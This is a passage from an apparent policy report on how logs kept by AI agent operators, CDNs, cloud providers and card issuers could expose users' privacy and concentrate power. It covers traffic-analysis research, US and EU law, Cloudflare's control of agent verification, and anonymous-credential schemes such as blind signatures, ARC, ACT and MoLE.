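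A simplified calculation shows why so few purchases are enough to identify someone. Suppose 100 of the 1.1 million people visit one bakery on Monday and 100 visit one restaurant on Tuesday. If the two choices were unrelated, the expected number of people who visited both would be 100 × 100 ÷ 1,100,000, or about 0.01. Someone known to have visited both would almost certainly be the only one. In practice, the groups overlap more because neighbours use the same shops, so identifying someone usually takes more than two purchases.

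Making the data less precise helped only a little. The researchers grouped shops into clusters of 350, dates into periods of 15 days and prices into broad bands. Four purchases then singled out fewer than 15 percent of people, but ten purchases still singled out more than 80 percent. An agent that pays for individual web pages could make ten payments in a minute. If it made each payment separately with a stablecoin on a public blockchain, anyone could see the times and amounts.

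Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2018), in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, dispute what these results mean. A person who is unique among 1.1 million cardholders may not be unique in a country of several million people. Identifying the person behind a unique record also requires linking it to a source that names them. They also argue that the original researchers blurred the data crudely and that better methods can prevent unique matches.

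These objections are strong when a company publishes a carefully prepared dataset for research, but much weaker for the records of agents, because the other intermediaries hold the information needed to link those records to a person. In Nora's case, the CDN's log contains the place and time of several purchases, and the card issuer already has her name.

### What telephone records revealed

The US National Security Agency once collected telephone metadata in bulk, on the theory that it was less sensitive than the calls themselves. Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016) tested that theory in *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*. According to The Daily Dot, 823 volunteers let an Android app collect records of their calls and text messages, but not the content, and the researchers could identify the overwhelming majority of them.

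The researchers could also infer sensitive facts just by looking up who owned the phone numbers. One volunteer had received a long call from a cardiology group, talked to a medical laboratory and called a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. Public sources confirmed that he had a heart condition.

Boing Boing (2016) quotes the researchers' caution that the dataset was "small and unrepresentative", so it is weak evidence of how often such inferences would succeed in a whole population. But the heart patient's case shows how a few contacts can reveal a diagnosis. The network addresses an agent contacts can reveal information in the same way as telephone numbers when each address belongs to a single organisation. A CDN's address reveals less, because thousands of sites may share it.

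### Inferring topics and traits from encrypted traffic

An internet provider or the owner of a Wi-Fi network cannot read encrypted traffic, but can still see the size, timing and direction of its packets, the small units in which data travels. Language models usually send their answers piece by piece as they write, so these measurements vary with the text. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, used them to infer the language and topic of conversations on the ChatGPT website.

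McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, extended this to 28 models. The two Microsoft researchers sent each model 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, each many times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained software to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic. For 17 models, the software scored above 98 percent on a measure that rewards both finding the target conversations and avoiding false alarms.

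For 17 models, they also projected that an observer could find 5 to 20 percent of conversations about money laundering with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned it. The experiment is too small to support that projection firmly. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as one in 4,000. At that rate, an observer would flag two or three innocent conversations for every one about money laundering that took place, and would still miss most of those about money laundering.

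Agents produce more distinctive traffic than chatbots because they search, wait for tools and fetch files. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used this traffic to identify which of 50 agents someone was using with about 87 percent accuracy. They then used the mix of agents to guess which of 12 broad occupational groups each user belonged to. For 3,306 simulated users in occupations that make heavy use of language models, the right group was among the top three guesses 74 percent of the time. When they used the stated preferences of 49 real people, the figure was 69 percent. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time if the groups were equally common.

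Groups of agents that work together also leave recognisable patterns in their network traffic. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, identified which of ten kinds of task a group was doing with up to 91 percent accuracy, and could still detect the task from one agent's traffic. For single conversations, they chose the correct category from six options 77 percent of the time. In both tests, the observer knew the possible answers and where each session began and ended. A real observer would know neither, so these figures probably overstate the danger.

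*PersonaFingerprint* (2026) tested whether traffic could also reveal what kind of person was browsing. Language models played fifteen invented characters on real websites. Software trained only to recognise the websites also captured information about the characters, which improved guesses about them by 20 to 30 percentage points over a baseline. A network company that bought software to classify websites could therefore, with little extra work, adapt it to classify people. Human visitors may behave less consistently than characters played by a model.

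Most of these methods require a record of every packet, which compute providers and CDNs have little reason to store for long. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs much less data. It was tested on agents that run on a user's own equipment and search the web to answer questions. These agents visit 70 to 140 domains for a single question, far more than most people would, and the list of domains reveals much of the question.

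The researchers gave a language model the list and asked it to reconstruct the user's instruction. GPT-4 then compared the reconstruction with the original on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average scores for 20 test questions.

| What the observer sees | Same goal | Same specific subject |
|---|---|---|
| All domains | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| A fifth of the domains | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Full page addresses | 0.81 | 0.62 |

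The reconstructions captured what the user wanted to do better than they captured the exact subject. Hiding four fifths of the domains made little difference. A CDN that served only a fifth of the sites could therefore often work out the aim of a search, if it could tell which requests belonged together. It would also have the full page addresses on those sites.

Jeong and colleagues then simulated a week of research by 35 invented people and tried to infer 32 traits for each, such as religion, job and marital status. They usually inferred 12 to 14 traits well, and at most 19, partly because they had written several traits into each person's questions. The best scores were for health insurance and military service, where an observer could do well by assuming that everyone has insurance and nobody is a veteran. But the scores improved as the researchers added more sessions, which is a reason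 to delete logs early.

### Constitutional protection in the United States

American investigators can obtain many such records without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but under the third-party doctrine it generally does not protect information that people have voluntarily given to a company. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Records of an agent's card payments and the network addresses it contacts closely resemble the records in those cases.

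The court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had used a court order, which was easier to get than a warrant, to obtain nearly 13,000 location points covering 127 days from a robbery suspect's phone companies. The court held, by five votes to four, that the government generally needs a warrant for seven days or more of such records. It stressed that the records were revealing and comprehensive, and that phones create them automatically.

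A month of Nora's agent logs might reveal more than a month of her movements, so a court could extend *Carpenter* to them. The government could answer that using an agent is optional, unlike carrying a phone, which is almost unavoidable. That argument will weaken if employers and public services start to expect people to use agents. The government could also point out that the Supreme Court called its decision narrow and left *Miller* and *Smith* in place. The Court did not rule on requests for data about every phone near a particular mast, which resemble a search for every customer behind a shared network address.

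Federal statutes fill some of the gap, for example by requiring legal process before a provider hands over the content of stored messages. But the Fourth Amendment applies only to the government, so it does not stop a company from analysing Nora's records for its own purposes or selling them to an advertiser.

### When agent logs are personal data in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies as well as public bodies. It covers any information about an identifiable person, even if the record contains no name. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a visitor's IP address can be personal data for a website that can legally find out who the visitor is. In September 2025 the court added that data with codes instead of names may be personal data for the company that can decode it, but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means of doing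 so.

The operator and the card issuer know who Nora is, so her agent's records are personal data for both. They may also be personal data for a CDN that receives only a hashed user ID, depending on whether it could realistically learn her name. An agent that compares steel prices for a manufacturer might produce no personal data until it emails a named salesperson. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent with access to files about identifiable people.

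If the GDPR applies, the company needs a legal basis and a specific purpose for keeping the log, and Nora can ask for a copy. Information about her health gets extra protection, and the court ruled in 2022 that this can cover information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. The CDN's record of her clinic booking would therefore probably qualify if it could identify her. New America argues that agents make these rules harder to apply, because nobody can say in advance which data an agent will combine to complete a task. This is a problem for the agents' operators, but a CDN or card issuer has a simpler job and could state its purposes much more precisely.

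### A lawsuit that stopped deletion

Data protection rules and privacy policies can limit how long companies keep records, but a court can order a company to keep records it planned to delete. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered it to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of how ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

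The order covered most ChatGPT accounts, whose holders had nothing to do with the lawsuit. It did not affect business customers whose agreements prevented OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs under the order ended in September 2025. In November the magistrate judge ordered the company to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats without identifying details, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

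The court order froze almost everyone's records because the judge could not know in advance which chats would matter. A freeze limited to 60 fraudulent orders would expose far fewer people, but a law on agent records would prevent broader court orders in unrelated lawsuits only if it explicitly barred them. Divorce lawyers, employers and insurers might want an agent's logs. Even with names removed from a chat or an email, people often describe their own lives in enough detail for an acquaintance to recognise them.

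### Break-ins at companies that serve investigators

Hackers can also steal records that a company keeps for legitimate investigations. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese government, had broken into several large US telephone and internet companies. The group stole customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. It also copied information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders.

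Since 1994, US law has required telephone companies to make their networks capable of court-ordered wiretaps. The intruders reached systems that companies used to carry out these orders. These systems are useful to a foreign spy because they show whom the government is watching and what those people say. A system that let investigators search agent records across compute providers, CDNs and card issuers would have the same weakness, and a thief who broke into it would find the records already joined.

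The Salt Typhoon hackers also stole ordinary business records, so the case does not show that wiretap systems caused the break-ins. Deleting records early would limit what an intruder finds on the first day, but one who stayed for months could copy new records as they arrived.

### Chilling effects and trust in agents

People may change their behaviour if they believe someone is watching, even if nobody misuses the records. Researchers call this a chilling effect. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) compared views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on the calculation. Many of the readers who stayed away were probably students, journalists and other people with a lawful interest.

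Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied 282 Google search terms in 11 countries over the same period. People searched less for terms that independent raters thought could get a user into trouble with the American government. Outside the United States, they also searched less for personally sensitive terms. But Sören Preibusch (2015), then at Microsoft, found that interest in privacy tools rose only briefly after the disclosures and that behaviour hardly changed overall.

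These results are compatible, because someone can avoid a few risky subjects without installing new software. But they concern a worldwide scandal about government surveillance. Routine logs at a CDN would attract far less attention, so most users might not react until a well-publicised leak or prosecution. An agent could broaden the effect, since Nora might hesitate to delegate a medical question or a letter to a solicitor, as well as to search for sensitive subjects.

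Surveys suggest that many people are already uneasy about agents. Biometric Update reports that half of the US adults in SEON's survey were uncomfortable letting an agent use their card details, and 43 percent doubted that they could tell whether an agent's request was legitimate. Signicat, a digital identity company, surveyed 4,050 consumers in Europe and found that 15 percent would trust AI with their digital identity. Both sponsors sell products marketed as solutions to these problems. The surveys also measure trust in agents generally, and people may distrust agents because of fraud or mistakes rather than surveillance. Discomfort does not always stop people from using agents, since most of SEON's respondents already used one every week.

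### How much agent logs add to existing records

Banks and websites already keep much of this information, so using an agent for card payments and ordinary web requests does not necessarily reveal more about the user. If Nora had booked her test herself, her card issuer would have recorded the same payment and the CDN could have logged the same page. The CDN would also have received the network address of her home or phone, which her internet provider can link to her. An agent's request reveals less about her if it comes from a data centre that many users share.

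Websites that cannot tell an agent's users apart may also turn to more intrusive measures. Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity says that many sites have locked agents out, and Biometric Update notes that demanding more data from users instead erodes privacy. Identity documents are especially risky to collect. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government IDs from a company that handled its customer support. Nora could cancel a stolen session identifier at once, but she could not change her face or date of birth.

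A shop that only needs to stop one misbehaving session could keep a log of the session identifier, the time and the pages visited, and delete it after a few weeks. That log would expose less than a passport scan, but it helps privacy only if it replaces the identity check. A bank that must verify its customers by law would keep both, and a shop worried about refund fraud might want both too.

The argument that the records already exist is much weaker for an operator's logs, because no bank or shop previously had a transcript of Nora's instructions, her message to her manager and her agent's reasoning about her problems. It is also weaker for payment systems that would give investigators more information than a card statement does, for example by automatically releasing the list of goods in an AP2 mandate.

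People's privacy is also protected partly because existing records are scattered across companies. An investigator can combine them, but has to approach each company and explain why. A common identifier would make combining them much easier for investigators, but also for thieves and any company that bought the data. If Nora's agent used a different identifier at each site, the clinic could still block her account, but the CDN could not use the identifiers to connect her test with her search for a flat.

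## Concentration of knowledge and power in a few companies

Spreading records across companies protects people less when a few companies serve most of the market. Cloud computing, content delivery and card payments are all concentrated, though to different degrees.

### Market shares in cloud computing, CDNs and cards

Three companies received 61 percent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group estimates reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon Web Services (AWS) received 26 percent, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent. Alibaba and Oracle followed with 4 percent each. A year earlier, the top three had a combined 62 percent.

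Cloudflare is by far the largest CDN, but its share depends on the measure. In July 2026 it served 23.9 percent of all websites and 83.9 percent of those with a known CDN or similar service, according to W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026). Of the web pages delivered through a CDN, Cloudflare served 58 percent, Google 21 percent and Amazon 7 percent, according to HTTP Archive's *CDN* (2025). HTTP Archive warns that its sample favours popular sites and does not measure true market shares. Cloudflare's share was lower among the top 1,000 sites with a known service, at 63.4 percent in March, according to W3Techs' *Usage of Cloudflare as reverse proxy service broken down by ranking* (2026).

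Visa handled 38.47 percent of purchases on the six global card networks in the first half of 2025, according to Nilson Report's *Global Brand Cards Worldwide*. A chart from the University of Iowa's Henry Fund (2026) puts UnionPay, which operates mainly in China, at 33 percent and Mastercard at 25 percent. These figures exclude national card schemes, which matter in parts of Europe. The ECB's *Most EU countries rely on international card schemes for card payments* (2025) found that international schemes accounted for about 61 percent of card transactions in the euro area in 2022.

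A government that wanted emergency contacts at compute providers could cover most of the market, measured by spending, with three agreements. Those agreements would help it quickly reach the large operators, who rent the most machines, but not a fraudster who uses one of the many smaller providers.

The same concentration gives a company like Cloudflare a wide view of what agents do. Jeong and colleagues could often infer a user's aim from a fifth of the domains an agent visited. If the domains an agent visits used Cloudflare as often as websites in general do, Cloudflare would serve about 24% of them. That would be enough for such inferences if it could link the requests to one another.

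### Companies that serve their competitors

Amazon went to court to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out of its store, yet Perplexity has used Amazon's cloud service, AWS, to train its models. A compute provider's billing records show how many machines a customer rents and when, so they would help Amazon estimate how fast a rival is growing. Amazon may never have used them this way, but Perplexity cannot check.

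Such overlaps are becoming more common. In TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), Synergy's chief analyst describes AI labs and newer cloud companies as "both partners and competitors" of the established providers. Anthropic rents machines from Amazon and Google, and it also entered Synergy's top ten cloud providers in the third quarter.

Amazon has faced a similar complaint about its online marketplace. In 2020 the European Commission accused it of using non-public data about independent sellers, such as their orders and revenue, to guide its own retail business. Amazon disagreed, but in December 2022 it made a binding promise not to use the data this way, and the Commission closed the case without finding a violation.

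A competitor could learn more from agent logs than from sales figures. The logs might show which shops a rival's agent compares before it buys, where it fails and which tasks its users give it most often. If a government required intermediaries to keep such logs for safety, it would also be requiring some of them to collect market research on their competitors.

### Control of the approved-agent list

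Cloudflare's directory of bots and agents influences which ones can use a large part of the web. To be verified, an agent must identify itself reliably, for example with a Web Bot Auth signature, and must not abuse its access. Cloudflare also plans to require operators of verified agents to control abusive users.

Both existing conditions are reasonable, but Cloudflare alone decides whether an agent meets them. Its dashboard does not tell applicants why they were rejected, so they have to ask Cloudflare's support staff. An operator can also lose its place after an honest mistake. Cloudflare's examples of breaches include an unfixed security flaw and an attack that compromises the operator's IP addresses. An earlier version of the rules, Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy*, required traffic of more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains.

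Website owners can change Cloudflare's default settings, but many probably don't. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* points out that the default block on pages with advertisements stops product-comparison tools from reading many of the pages they need.

Cloudflare's categories can also be too broad to express a site owner's policy. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point* discusses a planned tool that turns three settings (search, agents and training) into a robots.txt file. Its writer allows crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity because they bring his pages to readers, and blocks two others that offer him nothing in return. All five companies train models, so he cannot express this policy with the three settings. He could turn the tool off and write the file himself, but Cloudflare plans to switch it on by default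 for new customers.

Agent Community accepts Web Bot Auth as the right way to sign requests. It objects that Cloudflare checks the signatures, sets the policy and supplies the analysis, so the list of verified agents is closed even though the signing standard is open. It concedes that careful vetting makes verified status more reliable for websites, but it wants a neutral directory not owned by any company that verifies agents.

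Cloudflare has answers to parts of this criticism. Agents do not have to identify themselves, and the company develops its standards in public at the IETF. In an April 2026 post on anonymous credentials, Cloudflare wrote that "no single gatekeeper" should control participation and that websites should choose whose credentials to trust. It proposed testing new methods by whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device or browser and still access the web.

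An open standard lets Akamai or a small website check the same signature as Cloudflare, but it does not oblige Cloudflare to explain a rejection. Identification also remains optional only while enough sites admit anonymous agents. In its April post, Cloudflare acknowledges a similar danger, that a system for proving something about a visitor can become a way to demand that proof.

The group behind Trusted Agent Delegation could make these decisions less dependent on one company. Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity say that agent builders, payment companies and identity checkers will take part. But as Rijo notes, they had not named the members by early November, so it was unclear whether small developers or privacy groups would have a say.

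### Cloudflare's business on both sides

Cloudflare earns money both from website owners who want to control agents and from developers who want their agents to get in. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) describes tools that let site owners see who is visiting, decide who gets in and charge for access. For agents, the company rents out remote browsers and is building wallets and readable names. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, is quoted in Pipeline calling these names and wallets "the identity and payment infrastructure the agentic web needs to function". According to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*, shops can also rely on the company to check agents under Visa's and Mastercard's protocols.

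Each of these services can increase demand for the others. As more sites block unknown agents, developers gain more from a Cloudflare identity, and as more sites charge for access, a Cloudflare wallet becomes more useful. Some of Cloudflare's competitors also need its approval. Browserbase and Anchor Browser, for example, compete with Cloudflare's Browser Rendering service, and Lee places all three in the category of signed agents.

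Cloudflare has reasons to be fair. A shop would not keep paying a CDN that turned away good customers, and rivals would probably complain if it favoured its own browser. But websites cannot easily notice the sales they lose when the CDN wrongly rejects an agent, because the customer never arrives.

### Pressure from governments and campaigners

Companies that can cut off agents may do so because someone powerful asks them to. In late November 2010, WikiLeaks began publishing leaked American diplomatic cables. Amazon removed the site from its servers on 1 December, a day after a senator's staff contacted the company. Amazon denied acting on a government request and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service. Within a week, PayPal, Mastercard and Visa had stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks.

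No court had ordered this blockade, and in January 2011 the US Treasury said it did not have enough evidence to put WikiLeaks on a sanctions list. WikiLeaks claimed the blockade cost it 95 percent of its revenue. In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Visa's local partner to process the donations again, more than two years after they stopped.

Private campaigners have also put pressure on payment companies. In July 2025 the Australian group Collective Shout urged them to stop serving online shops that sold games depicting rape and incest. Valve soon removed some adult games from its Steam shop, and a smaller shop, itch.io, hid all its adult content from search while it reviewed the material. Mastercard said it had not demanded any restrictions. Valve replied that payment processors and their banks had cited Mastercard's rules. A developer who had lost sales could not easily tell which company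 to appeal to.

Governments can also use the law to cut people off from these companies' services. The United States imposed sanctions on Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, in August 2025. He later told Le Monde that American companies, including Amazon and PayPal, had closed his accounts. European officials worry about similar pressure on a larger scale. The Irish Times' *European alternatives to Visa and Mastercard ‘urgently’ needed, says banking chief* (2026) reports their warning that the dominance of Visa and Mastercard could become a weapon if transatlantic relations worsened. Two thirds of euro area countries depend entirely on international schemes for card payments in shops, according to The Brussels Times' *ECB pushes digital euro, exposing reliance on non-European payment systems*.

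Agent identifiers would make this kind of pressure more precise. A government that disliked a campaign group could press Visa to block the agent that handles the group's donations, while its bank account stayed open. Fewer people would notice than in 2010, and the group might take days to find out why its payments were failing.

### Outages at AWS and Cloudflare

A technical fault at a dominant company can cut off even more people than a deliberate block. On 20 October 2025 an error in AWS's automated systems made a widely used database service unreachable in its Northern Virginia region, which disrupted the many other AWS services that depended on it. The disruption lasted about 15 hours and affected Snapchat, Signal, several British banks and many others. For much of that time customers in the region had trouble starting new machines, and for a shorter period some could not sign in. An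 operator trying to stop a harmful agent might have been unable to reach its own controls.

Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 began in the system it uses to detect bots. A database change doubled the size of a file that this system sends to Cloudflare's servers. The file exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the software that relays web traffic. ChatGPT, X and many other sites were unavailable for up to three hours, and Cloudflare needed almost three more hours to restore everything. Some servers ran older software that did not crash but scored every visitor as definitely a bot, so sites that blocked bots also turned away people. Many customers could not switch off bot detection because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had failed. On 5 December a different fault interrupted about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes.

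If every shop had to check agents with Cloudflare before accepting an order, a fault like the one in November would stop honest shopping agents everywhere. Shops could accept unchecked orders during an outage, but that would give fraudsters a reason to wait for an outage or cause one. A shop could reduce the damage by storing recently used keys and checking signatures itself, at least for small orders.

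### Independent registries and a free certifier

Web Bot Auth allows several organisations to keep their own lists of trusted agents, as Visa already does for shopping agents. If websites accepted agents listed in any of five registries, no single registry could exclude a developer from the web. However, halting an agent would take longer because all five would have to remove it. The registries could share urgent removals within minutes and each review the decision afterwards. Each registry would also need an incentive to be strict, since operators would prefer the one with the weakest checks.

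Web certificates offer a model for part of this. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, has issued free certificates since 2015, and hundreds of millions of websites now use them. Its software automatically checks that the applicant controls the domain, and a site needs no minimum traffic to qualify. Browser makers decide which certifiers to trust and can drop one that breaks the rules, as Google did with Symantec in 2018. Cloudflare's April post calls this system the closest precedent for holding participants accountable through shared rules.

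A free certifier for agents could confirm that an operator controls its key and answers an emergency contact. A small developer could pass the same test as OpenAI. Shops would still need some record of how an agent behaves, because the certificate would not cover conduct. Fraudulent websites can already get certificates from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that certifies websites. Let's Encrypt has also become the largest certifier in the world, which suggests that a non-profit would not prevent concentration. But it does not sell firewalls or wallets, so it has less to gain from refusing a certificate than a company that does.

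### Appeals, transparency reports and limits on the use of logs

A right of appeal would be an easy improvement. A CDN could remove an agent immediately in an emergency, give the operator a reason within a day, and let an outside reviewer decide if the two still disagreed. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to explain suspensions and handle complaints, but it treats an ordinary CDN as a caching service, so these duties would not help an operator that Cloudflare had removed from its list. Because detailed reasons could teach a fraudster how to avoid detection, the reviewer could see the full evidence while the operator received only a summary.

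Cloudflare publishes figures on the requests it receives from governments. Each company could publish similar figures on how many agents it rejected or removed, its reasons, and how many appeals it received and granted. These figures should count competitors' agents separately. Search Engine Journal's article on robots.txt shows why outsiders want such data. Cloudflare claimed that some crawlers use inconsistent settings as an excuse to ignore a site's wishes, but it did not say which crawlers or how many.

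Governments could also forbid companies from using safety logs for commercial purposes. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the largest platforms may not use their business customers' non-public data to compete with those customers. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether AWS and Microsoft's Azure should fall under that law. For agent logs, safety and commercial uses would be hard to separate, because Cloudflare studies traffic to improve its bot detection and then sells the detection. A workable rule could permit that use but prohibit using the logs for advertising, pricing or product planning. Auditors would need a record of which employees opened the logs, since a company's competitors cannot observe what its staff read.

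### Liability in place of compulsory refusal

If a law required every CDN and payment company to refuse unlisted agents, agents would in effect need a licence to use the web. Liability rules would instead let companies choose whether to accept unlisted agents. Card payments already work this way to some extent. If a shop uses 3-D Secure, an extra check on online card purchases, the card issuer usually bears the loss from a fraudulent order. Biometric Update reports that Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity think shifting liability has become 3-D Secure's main function. A similar rule could let a shop accept an unregistered agent at its own risk, which it might sensibly do for a £10 book but not for a £2,000 laptop.

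Liability works less well when the harm falls on strangers. A compute provider loses nothing if its customer's agent breaks into a hospital, unless the hospital can sue. But a provider facing unlimited claims would drop any customer who looked risky, including security researchers and unpopular charities. A law could protect providers that act promptly on credible reports and offer an appeal, and hold liable only those that ignore such reports.

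### Splitting records among companies

Splitting agent records among companies makes some abuses harder. A dishonest employee or a thief gets only some of the records, and a company that holds one layer's records cannot use them to study a competitor's whole business. But splitting records does not limit the power of a company that runs a list of approved agents, since Cloudflare can reject an agent's application to its list without any logs.

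Dividing power among several companies also gives limited protection against governments. Each company can challenge a demand it receives, but a government with legal authority can send demands to all of them. The companies also may not decide independently, as several dropped WikiLeaks within a week.

Splitting records among companies slows investigators most when they do not know which company to ask next, because that company may delete its logs before another company's answer leads investigators to it. In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI took a week to realise that they should compare their evidence.

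A more serious weakness is that one company may hold several of the parts.

| Company | Runs customers' programs | CDN | Payments | Agents or tools for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | AWS | CloudFront | Amazon Pay | Alexa+ |
| Google | Google Cloud | Cloud CDN | Google Pay; designed AP2 | Gemini |
| Cloudflare | Workers | Its main business | Wallets and Monetization Gateway, both still limited in autumn 2026 | Browser Rendering |

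If an agent ran on Google Cloud, visited shops through Google's CDN and paid with Google Pay, splitting records by type of service would leave all of them at Google. Any rule against combining records would have to apply between a company's departments as well as between companies.

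## Techniques that limit what companies and investigators learn

If a rule forbids combining records, staff can break it without outsiders noticing. Cryptography can set firmer restrictions. It can let a website check that a visitor has stayed within a limit without learning who the visitor is, and let a company store a log that it cannot open alone. These restrictions can also hinder people who need to stop a harmful agent.

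### How a blind signature hides a visitor

An anonymous credential is a cryptographic token that proves its holder has a right or property without revealing who the holder is. Privacy Pass is an IETF standard for simple tokens of this kind. Cloudflare handles billions of these tokens a day, mostly for services that hide their users' network addresses.

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how sites could use such tokens to limit the users of an AI agent. Suppose each user may make 100 requests an hour:

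1. The user logs in to the agent's operator. The user's software picks a random number, called a nullifier, and disguises it with a second random number. This is called blinding.
2. The operator confirms that the user has not already had 100 tokens that hour. An issuer, a company whose signatures websites trust, then signs the blinded number without seeing the original.
3. The user's software removes the blinding, which leaves a valid signature on the original nullifier. The nullifier and the signature together form a token.
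4. The agent presents the token with a request. The site checks the signature, confirms that it has never seen this nullifier before, and lets the request through.

A property of the signature method makes the blinding work. This example uses small numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the power of 7, an exponent only the issuer knows, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it. The nullifier is 2 and the blinding number is 5.

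| Step | Calculation | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 2 × 5³ = 250, remainder 19 | User and issuer |
| Sign | 19⁷, remainder 13 | User and issuer |
| Unblind | 13 ÷ 5 = 29, because 5 × 29 = 145 leaves remainder 13 | User and, later, the site |
| Check | 29³, remainder 2, which matches the nullifier | Site |

The issuer has seen 19 and 13, and the site has seen 2 and 29. They cannot match these numbers even if they share their records, because any other usable nullifier would also have produced 19 with some blinding number. Real systems use numbers of more than 600 digits, so nobody can work out the issuer's secret.

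### From single tokens to a running balance

Single-use tokens are clumsy for agents. Every request needs its own token, and using the same token at two sites would let them link the visits. A site also cannot cancel a user's remaining tokens after an attack, so a user with 100 tokens who misbehaves on the first request can still use the other 99.

*Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies a credential, ARC, that the issuer signs once and the user can present a fixed number of times without anyone being able to link the presentations. In Cloudflare's measurements, preparing 1,000 uses took a server 1.35 milliseconds with ARC and 99 milliseconds with a fast type of single-use token. Checking an ARC presentation is slower than checking a token, however, so over all 1,000 uses the server would spend about 0.74 seconds on ARC and 0.16 seconds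 on the tokens.

ARC still doesn't let a site withdraw a credential. Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), a related design, make this possible by giving each credential a hidden balance. The user's software uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the balance is large enough without revealing anything else. After each request, the site either returns a fresh credential with a new balance or withdraws access by refusing to return one.

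For now, both ARC and ACT require the issuer and the website to hold the same private key, so a credential issued by Cloudflare would work only at sites behind Cloudflare. This would add to the company's influence over agents. Versions that any site could check are possible but take more computing time.

### Limiting one user of a shared agent

The bank in the earlier example, which notices one of an assistant's clients guessing passwords, could use ACT to limit that client without needing its name or a stable identifier. For example, each client might receive one credential a week, with 20 credits. The client would deposit 6 credits for each login attempt, and the bank would refund 5 if the password was correct.

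An honest client loses 1 credit per login and can log in 15 times. Someone who guesses wrongly three times has 2 credits left and cannot try again that week. The bank never learns which client it has stopped, and the other clients keep their access even though their requests come from the same assistant and perhaps the same network address.

The block ends when the operator issues the next week's credentials. The bank can't tell the operator whom to exclude, because neither company can connect the spent credential with the person who received it. If the guesser eventually gets into someone's account, investigators can prove that a valid credential accompanied the request, but not whose it was, even with a court order and the full cooperation of both companies.

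Other records may still identify the guesser. An operator that hosts the agent can log its actions, and an investigator could ask the operator which user's agent contacted the bank at 22:14. If the operator also runs the blinding software and keeps the nullifiers, the user is anonymous to websites but not to the operator. Attribution becomes difficult only when the user's own device does the blinding and nobody keeps a matching activity log.

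Credentials also protect people less once they buy something. The refund fraudster has to give the shop a delivery address and a card number, and these remain useful leads. An agent that only reads pages or posts comments reveals far less about its user.

### MOLE and the companies that vouch for users

In Cloudflare's example, the AI platform vouches for its own users. A wider scheme, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), would let many kinds of companies vouch for their users. Its backers include Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify (Tarre, 2026, *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard*). Engineers from Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare have since taken a design with the same structure, called MOLE, to the IETF.

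*Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) describes a system of anchors and moderators. An anchor is an organisation that already knows a user, such as a service with paying subscribers, and gives that user a few endorsements. A moderator controls access to one or more websites. It accepts an endorsement from any anchor it trusts, issues a credential in return, and adjusts the credential's hidden state as the user behaves well or badly.

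The moderator learns that one of its trusted anchors vouched for the user, but not which one. Otherwise a site might discover that a visitor subscribes to a particular dating service or newspaper. Schlesinger and colleagues intend this privacy to hold even if anchors and moderators collude, and even against a future quantum computer, since someone could record today's exchanges and analyse them later. Cloudflare's *The post-quantum future of web privacy* (2026) is about the same threat.

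Mozilla's *PACT* describes two ways to include AI agents. An agent can carry its user's credentials, so the user loses access if the agent misbehaves, or the agent's operator can become an anchor and vouch for its agents. If several websites share a moderator, bad behaviour at one reduces access at all of them, so a moderator could block a credential across many shops without knowing who holds it.

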